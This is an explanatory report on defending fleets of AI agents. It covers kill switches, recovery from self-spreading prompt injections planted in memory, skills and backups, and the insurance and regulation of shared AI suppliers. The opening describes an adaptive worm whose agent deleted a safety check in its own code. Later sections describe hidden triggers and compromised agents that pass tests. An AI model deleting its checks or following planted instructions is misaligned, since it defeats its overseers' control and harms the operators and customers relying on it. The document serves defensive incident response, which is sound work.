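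Something outside the compromised system has to enforce the expiry, because an agent could delete a permission check in its own editable code, as the adaptive worm did with a safety check. For a software agent, the broker that holds its credentials can refuse to act, or the cloud provider can shut down its virtual machine. For a robot, a small separate circuit can disconnect the motors.

Most fleets should probably use expiring permissions, with a separate remote switch for each cell. If the 10,000 agents are split evenly into ten cells whose switches have different keys, a thief with one key can stop only 1,000 of them. The operator has to use all ten switches in a real emergency, which is a minor drawback. Any machine that can injure someone also needs a switch on its body, because that switch still works when the other controls have failed.

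### Isolate, revoke and keep the evidence

Once the fleet has stopped, Matsuoka would begin with measures that work even if nobody yet knows where the malicious instruction is or what triggers it. The operator blocks outside connections, turns off automatic forwarding and synchronisation between agents, makes shared storage read-only, and separates the affected machines. The machines should stay switched on where possible, because switching them off erases their working memory, including the text an agent was reading when it misbehaved.

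Matsuoka revokes credentials as part of this first response. Isolating the agents even slightly before revoking their credentials gives an intruder who sees credentials failing less chance to use the remaining ones to obtain more. Revocation also has to be complete. If each of the 10,000 agents has three credentials and the process misses one in 1,000, 30 still work. Trivy's team replaced its credentials incompletely in March 2026, and the attackers regained access as a result. The operator should issue new credentials only to agents it has rebuilt, since an intruder still on a machine would receive the replacement.

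Before rebuilding anything, investigators copy the logs held outside the agents and record hashes of everything that could carry an instruction. Matsuoka's list includes the model, its prompt templates, start-up instructions, skills, tool descriptions, memory databases, summaries and stored experiences. Comparing only the model's weights could miss the places where malicious instructions are most likely to be hidden. The evidence also helps to establish when the compromise began, which investigators need to know to tell which backups are clean.

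Copying 10,000 complete machines could take days, which is longer than customers can wait. A reasonable compromise is to keep the central logs for all of them and full copies of perhaps 100, including the machines whose agents misbehaved first.

### Why a new model is not enough

A company that finds its agents leaking data may suspect the model and replace it. This helps only if the model was the problem.

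| Where the instruction is | Does replacing the model remove it? | What to rebuild from |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, if the replacement is clean | A release that the company has checked |
| Memory and summaries | No | Records that show where each entry came from |
| Skills and tools | No | Fixed versions on an approved list |
| Start-up commands and configuration | No | A signed copy that agents can't change |
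| Shared files and message boards | No | A copy from before the compromise, or an empty one |

Suppose 400 of the 10,000 agents have a malicious instruction in their memory, and the company installs a fresh model on every machine but doesn't clear the memories. At the next start, the harness loads the old notes into the new model, and the 400 agents are compromised again. If the branching number is still 1.8, the outbreak eventually reaches about 73% of the fleet. A more resistant model could stop the growth by bringing the branching number below 1, but the instruction would stay in the files until someone removed it.

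If the operator misses even a few agents during cleanup, they can start another large outbreak. At a branching number of 1.8, the chance of this is 73% with one missed agent and 99.9% with five. These figures assume that the operator does not also immunise agents while cleaning them, for instance by adding a tested warning or blocking the route by which the instruction spread.

Hidden rules that remain in systems after an incident may also be more dangerous than they were before it. Matsuoka points out that a hidden rule's trigger becomes a reusable vulnerability once it is known. After investigators publish their findings, anyone can set off a rule that perhaps only one attacker could set off before.

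Restoring from a backup can also bring the instruction back. If an attacker planted it 60 days before anyone noticed and the company keeps backups for 30 days, every backup contains it. Suppose the delay before discovery averages 60 days and follows an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones rare. Thirty days of backups then include a clean copy in only 39% of cases, while 180 days include one in 95%. The agents' accounts must not be able to delete backups or shorten how long the company keeps them. Matsuoka also recommends keeping at least one copy offline or under separate administrators.

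Restoring an agent's whole memory from a backup, even an old one, also restores any planted entries. Matsuoka therefore advises rebuilding memories and search indexes from records whose origin is known. For example, a customer's address can be restored from the customer database, but a note that says "finance has approved transfers to this account" should be left out if nothing shows who wrote it.

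Some durable state may be undocumented. An inventory made from design documents would have missed the message board that OpenAI's agents used in 2026, so investigators should also check what the agents were reading and writing.

### Versioned state

Restoring a self-modifying agent's original release also removes everything useful it has learned. Operators can avoid this by saving each change as a separate version, along with its time, source and the earlier changes it drew on.

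Suppose an agent saves 20 changes a day for 60 days, and one of the changes on day 10 came from a malicious email. Without saved versions, the company has to either keep a possibly compromised agent or go back to the original. With dated versions, it can return to the end of day 9, losing 51 days of learning, or 1,020 changes. If each change also lists the earlier changes it drew on, the company can remove the bad one and any changes based on it. If those make up 5% of the later changes, it loses about 50.

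This works less well than it does for ordinary software. An agent may have used an entry without recording it, so some of the entry's descendants may go undetected. The company also can't expect the same results if it reruns the agent's 60 days without the email, because a language model's answers vary and the outside world has changed. It can only reapply the saved changes that look unaffected. Even this is impossible for weights, so the practical choice is to save copies of them regularly, restore one from before the model was trained on the malicious example, and retrain on data that someone has checked.

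Like the record of changes described earlier, the version history and the program that restores it have to be outside the agent's control. Storage is rarely a serious obstacle for memory and skills. If each change takes ten kilobytes, the whole fleet produces two gigabytes a day. Copies of a large model's weights take far more space, so an operator that retrains its models may be able to keep only a few dozen copies.

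### Rejoining in stages

Rebuilt agents should join a clean network rather than the old one. If the company rebuilds 1,000 agents a day and returns each batch to the shared channels that the other 9,000 still use, the first batch may be compromised again before the second is ready. Synchronisation is especially risky because an agent that hasn't been rebuilt can copy its old memory into one that has, without either doing anything unusual.

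Matsuoka would restore network access and messaging gradually, after the operator has replaced the credentials, checked the broker's rules and tested a small group of agents. The company might start with 100 agents that can read but not send, then let them message each other, and restore their ability to issue refunds last. A dormant instruction may not take effect for months, so besides watching the agents work, the testers should feed them documents resembling the original attack and plant false secrets to see whether any leak. Matsuoka adds that the tests need to cover restarts, restored backups, synchronised profiles and contact with other agents, because old state tends to return at those points.

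The criteria for passing a test also matter, because an agent may recognise or refuse an attack and still be compromised in some other way. Matsuoka places more weight on whether an external broker blocked the action and whether the system recovered without loss, because those results don't depend on the model's honesty. A company can rehearse all this before an incident by planting a harmless instruction in a few agents and timing how long its staff take to remove every copy.

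Apollo Go's return to Wuhan has taken much longer than a software rollout. By late June its cars were running again in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen, but not in Wuhan, 王 reports. Another iFeng report, 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), says that people could hail the cars in three Wuhan districts by 3 August. The national pause on new robotaxi permits, described in The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*, had ended by 23 July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026).

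The restart avoided the busy city centre, and in one district the app accepted orders but often no car was available. In November Wuhan officials were still describing road tests in a single district, ahead of a phased return to commercial service. Starting on quiet roads limits the harm if the cars stop again. But without a published cause, outsiders can't tell whether Apollo Go has fixed the fault or is only running the cars where another stoppage would block less traffic.

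## Incentives, insurance and regulation

Cells, fallbacks and spare capacity cost their owner money, but much of the benefit goes to other companies and the public. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality. A firm that counts only its own losses will spend too little on protection, even if its managers understand the risk.

### Two firms and one provider

Suppose two payment companies run on hosted AI agents, and each has to choose a provider. Provider A has a 2% chance each year of a day-long outage, and provider B has a 3% chance. The providers charge the same price, and their outages are independent. A day's outage costs a company $10 million. If both companies are down on the same day, shops can't take card payments at all, which costs the public another $200 million.

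| Providers chosen | Expected yearly loss to the two companies | Expected yearly loss to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Both use A | $400,000 | $4 million |
| One uses A, the other B | $500,000 | About $330 |
| Both use B | $600,000 | $6 million |

If both companies use A, neither has a reason to move to B, because a company that moved would lose an extra $100,000 a year, while the public would save almost $4 million.

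Companies can have an even stronger incentive to share a provider. A company that fails alone may lose customers to its rival, but customers cannot switch if the rival is down too. Suppose an outage costs a company $10 million when its rival is still running, but only $6 million when both are down. The company would then choose its rival's provider even if that provider had a 3% chance of failing and the alternative had a 2% chance, because its expected loss would be $180,000 instead of $200,000.

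### Why firms spend too little on prevention

The same problem affects security spending when a breach at one company can spread to another. Suppose that, without precautions, attackers would break into each of two linked companies once every ten years. A breach costs the victim $10 million and has a 50% chance of spreading to the other company, from which it can spread back. Stopping a share *c* of the outside attacks costs a company $2 million × *c*² a year, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

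If *t* is the chance that a breach spreads, the expected number of breaches a year at the first company is

0.1 × [(1 − *c*₁) + *t*(1 − *c*₂)] / (1 − *t*²)

The division by 1 − *t*² accounts for breaches that go back and forth between the companies. When the first company raises *c*₁, it reduces its own breaches and also reduces the second company's by *t* times as much. It ignores the benefit to the second company, so the best level for the pair is 1 + *t* times the level each company chooses. Here each company chooses to stop a third of attacks, while the best level for the pair is half.

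| What the other company stops | This company's yearly cost if it stops a third | If it stops half |
|---|---|---|
| A third of attacks | $1.56 million | $1.61 million |
| Half of attacks | $1.44 million | $1.50 million |

Both companies would be better off if each stopped half. But each saves about $56,000 a year by stopping only a third, whatever the other does.

Nagaraj and Lee prove, for any number of firms, that each firm's shortfall in prevention is proportional to its reach to other firms through every path in the network. In their simulation of 200 firms with an average of six outgoing links, a mandatory minimum level of prevention, set at the best level for the group, lowered expected harm by 39%. The inputs are illustrative, so that percentage is not a forecast.

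In this model a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that voluntary coordination can't close the gap, and that only cutting the links or imposing a minimum standard will. That conclusion is too strong for two companies, which could sign a contract committing both to stopping half of attacks. It is more convincing for hundreds of companies that don't know how they are connected. The result also implies that the minimum should depend on how many others a firm can harm, so a small company that maintains a popular gateway might need to meet a higher standard than a much larger company with few links.

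### Accumulation risk

Insurers could correct some of this by charging more for dangerous arrangements. But they face a version of the same problem, called accumulation risk, in which one event produces many claims.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. Suppose also that the insurer must keep enough capital for a bad year, and that this capital costs 5% a year. The table compares separate accidents with a single event that hits every company.

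| | Separate accidents | One shared event |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims in a year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a bad year | About $130 million | $10 billion |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $30 million | $9.9 billion |
| Premium per company | $10,150 | $59,500 |

The expected loss is identical, but the shared event makes cover almost six times as expensive.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) divides the sources of accumulation risk in AI into single points of failure, correlated losses and losses from interaction. Adding a second model provider reduces the risk from only some of these sources.

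| Source | Example | Would a second model provider help? |
|---|---|---|
| Single point of failure | A model provider releases a faulty update | Yes, if it doesn't share the fault |
| Correlated losses | A court ruling makes many companies liable for their agents' mistakes | No |
| Interaction | Agents react to each other's trades and drive prices down | Not reliably, because agents on different models can still react to each other |

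The categories overlap. Trout and colleagues classify self-spreading prompt injections under correlated losses, although such attacks spread when agents interact. An insurer would need to know how those agents communicate, as well as which model they use.

Past claims are a poor guide to the largest losses. Nagaraj and Lee argue that most attackers want money and often prefer smaller, easier targets, so the claims record contains many separate losses. An attacker who wants to disrupt a whole industry may cause no claims until the attack succeeds. Past claims still offer some information about shared failures, since thieves compromised LiteLLM, a shared component. But an insurer that sets prices only from past claims will probably charge too little to cover a shared failure.

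### What AI insurance leaves out

As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that never mention AI, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers call this "silent coverage". They haven't priced the risk, and customers can't be sure that a claim will succeed.

Insurers have begun to remove AI from general liability cover. Since January 2026, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which writes model policies for American insurers, has let them exclude generative AI. Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms filed so far. Some specialist policies do cover invented answers, data leaks and similar failures, with limits of up to $50 million. The largest companies will need limits ten to a hundred times as high.

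Insurers currently control accumulation risk, the risk that one event causes many claims at once, by setting low coverage limits and excluding events such as large outages at model providers. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding failures of upstream models for now. A company may therefore be able to insure against a mistake in how it set up its agent, but not against a fault in the model. Without detailed logs, it may be impossible to prove which caused a loss.

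An insurance payout can also depend on how the policy defines an event. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew a faulty configuration update, but an automated process reapplied it, causing a second period of errors. Suppose the two periods cost a customer $800,000 and $600,000, and its policy covers losses above $1 million per event. The insurer pays $400,000 if they count as one event and nothing if they count as two.

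Exclusions and low limits change who pays for a loss. They give an uninsured company a somewhat stronger reason to build a safer system, but they don't require anyone to build one. A discount for using a different provider could have more effect. If an insurer's only customers were the two payment companies, it would need about $20 million in capital to cover a shared outage, but only about $10 million if they used different providers. If capital costs 5% a year, the second arrangement saves $500,000 a year and adds only $100,000 in expected claims. The insurer could therefore offer one company a discount of less than $400,000 a year to switch and still save money.

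To offer that discount, the insurer has to know which providers its customers use. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents depend on the same models, clouds and tools. They propose shared incident records, catastrophe models, and technical tests that affect a customer's premium. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with fires from electrical equipment. Its safety mark became a practical condition of insurance, and building codes later relied on its standards.

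That precedent shows that insurers can change how people build things, but an AI agent can change much faster than a light switch, so an old test result may be a poor guide to its current behavior. Trout and colleagues accept that AI standards would need much more frequent updates. Trout also works for a company that maintains one such standard, and so has a commercial interest in the use of such standards. Trout and colleagues expect even a mature private market to cope only with catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, and look to governments for most of the cover beyond that.

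### Oversight of shared suppliers in Europe

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to manage technology risks, test their systems, report incidents and control their dependence on suppliers. Shelby points out that an AI system supporting a financial service falls under these rules like any other technology.

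DORA also gives regulators direct oversight of suppliers they designate as critical. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), regulators can request information from these suppliers, investigate and inspect them, and issue recommendations. The law allows financial penalties in some circumstances.

Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Treasury designates them, and the Bank of England and two financial regulators oversee them jointly. Their rules require these suppliers to map what their critical services depend on, test those services against severe scenarios, report major incidents and assess their own compliance. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, notes that the oversight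 covers only specific systemic services, not a supplier's whole business.

| | EU | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Designated by early December 2026 | 19 suppliers | Nine suppliers |
| Cloud companies on the list | They include AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft | AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle |
| Others on the list | Other technology suppliers | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 |
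| Dedicated AI model developers | None | None |

Neither regime therefore directly oversees OpenAI or Anthropic. When a bank uses a model through a designated cloud company, supervision may cover the host but not the model's developer. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, European officials said that dedicated AI developers would probably meet DORA's criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Business Quarter reports that some AI companies have expressed interest in joining. Supervision might help them win cautious banks as customers, which could increase the concentration that worries regulators.

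### Does oversight change how anyone builds?

Direct oversight mainly produces information. The first annual report under DORA attributes a third of technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). This finding helps supervisors decide where to look, but it doesn't provide banks with alternative suppliers.

An inspection can lead to a change in architecture if, for example, an inspector finds an old signing key and recommends that the supplier retire it. It is less clear how far European regulators can push an American company. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the list includes some EU subsidiaries, but that control over cloud providers could still be limited.

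Britain's rules for the financial firms themselves may do more. Each firm has to set a maximum tolerable disruption for every important service and show that it can stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario. If a bank sets a four-hour limit for payments, it can't depend entirely on one cloud region, because the AWS outage of October 2025 lasted more than 14 hours. The bank has to build a fallback or change the service.

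Twenty banks could each name the same provider in their backup plans, and that provider might have room for only three of them. Each plan would look reasonable on its own, but a supervisor who collects all 20 can see the problem. Reporting these plans can therefore be a necessary step towards better architecture, even though it doesn't change the architecture by itself.

Both regimes leave financial firms responsible for the risks from their suppliers. A firm using AI often can't know those risks, so Reed and colleagues would keep the firm primarily responsible but also give its suppliers duties that match what they know and control. These duties would be a sensible addition to designation, which reaches only the few largest suppliers.

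Nagaraj and Lee object that DORA and the British regime require firms to assess concentration but don't cap it. They favour caps, or a charge that rises with shared dependence, much as the most important banks have to hold extra capital. Britain's regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on who should pay for overseeing cloud providers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). A fee that only covers the regulators' costs would probably be too small to affect anyone's choice of provider.

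### China's pause on robotaxi permits

Bloomberg News reported that China had suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles after robotaxis stopped together in Wuhan. The suspension had ended by 23 July 2026.

A pause on permits limits how many more vehicles can join a fleet, and so how many a future fault can stop, but it doesn't change the vehicles already on the road. It also holds back companies whose cars never stopped, so they have a reason to care about a rival's safety but no power to improve it. Requiring companies to pass a test in which many cars lose their connection at once before they receive a permit would change how the vehicles are designed. China's draft national standard comes closer to this with its requirements for lost communications.

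### The cost of requiring several suppliers

Requiring every company to use several suppliers would be expensive and could weaken security. Staff would have to maintain more connections and protect more credentials, and the second supplier may be worse than the first. In the payment example, moving one company to provider B raises the expected number of outages from 0.04 to 0.05 a year.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the kind of harm. Two simultaneous payment outages do far more damage than two separate ones, so it is worth adding $100,000 to company losses to save the public nearly $4 million. Two thefts of customer records may do about the same damage whether or not they happen together. If the figures for A and B were risks of theft instead of outages, using both providers would simply mean 25% more thefts.

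Variety across the group doesn't require each company to use several providers, which answers the cost objection. If each payment company had to use both A and B, each would pay for two connections, and an intruder in either provider could still reach both companies. An annual charge of $150,000 on each company that shares its provider would work better. One company would move to B, because moving costs it only $100,000, and neither would then have to pay the charge.

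Where thousands of companies are involved, a regulator could make the charge rise with each provider's share of an important service. The regulator would have to check which sites the providers use, since a customer that uses both Claude and Grok, for example, may still depend on one site. A small company without a second AI supplier could avoid the charge by showing that its manual fallback can handle a full day's work with the model switched off.
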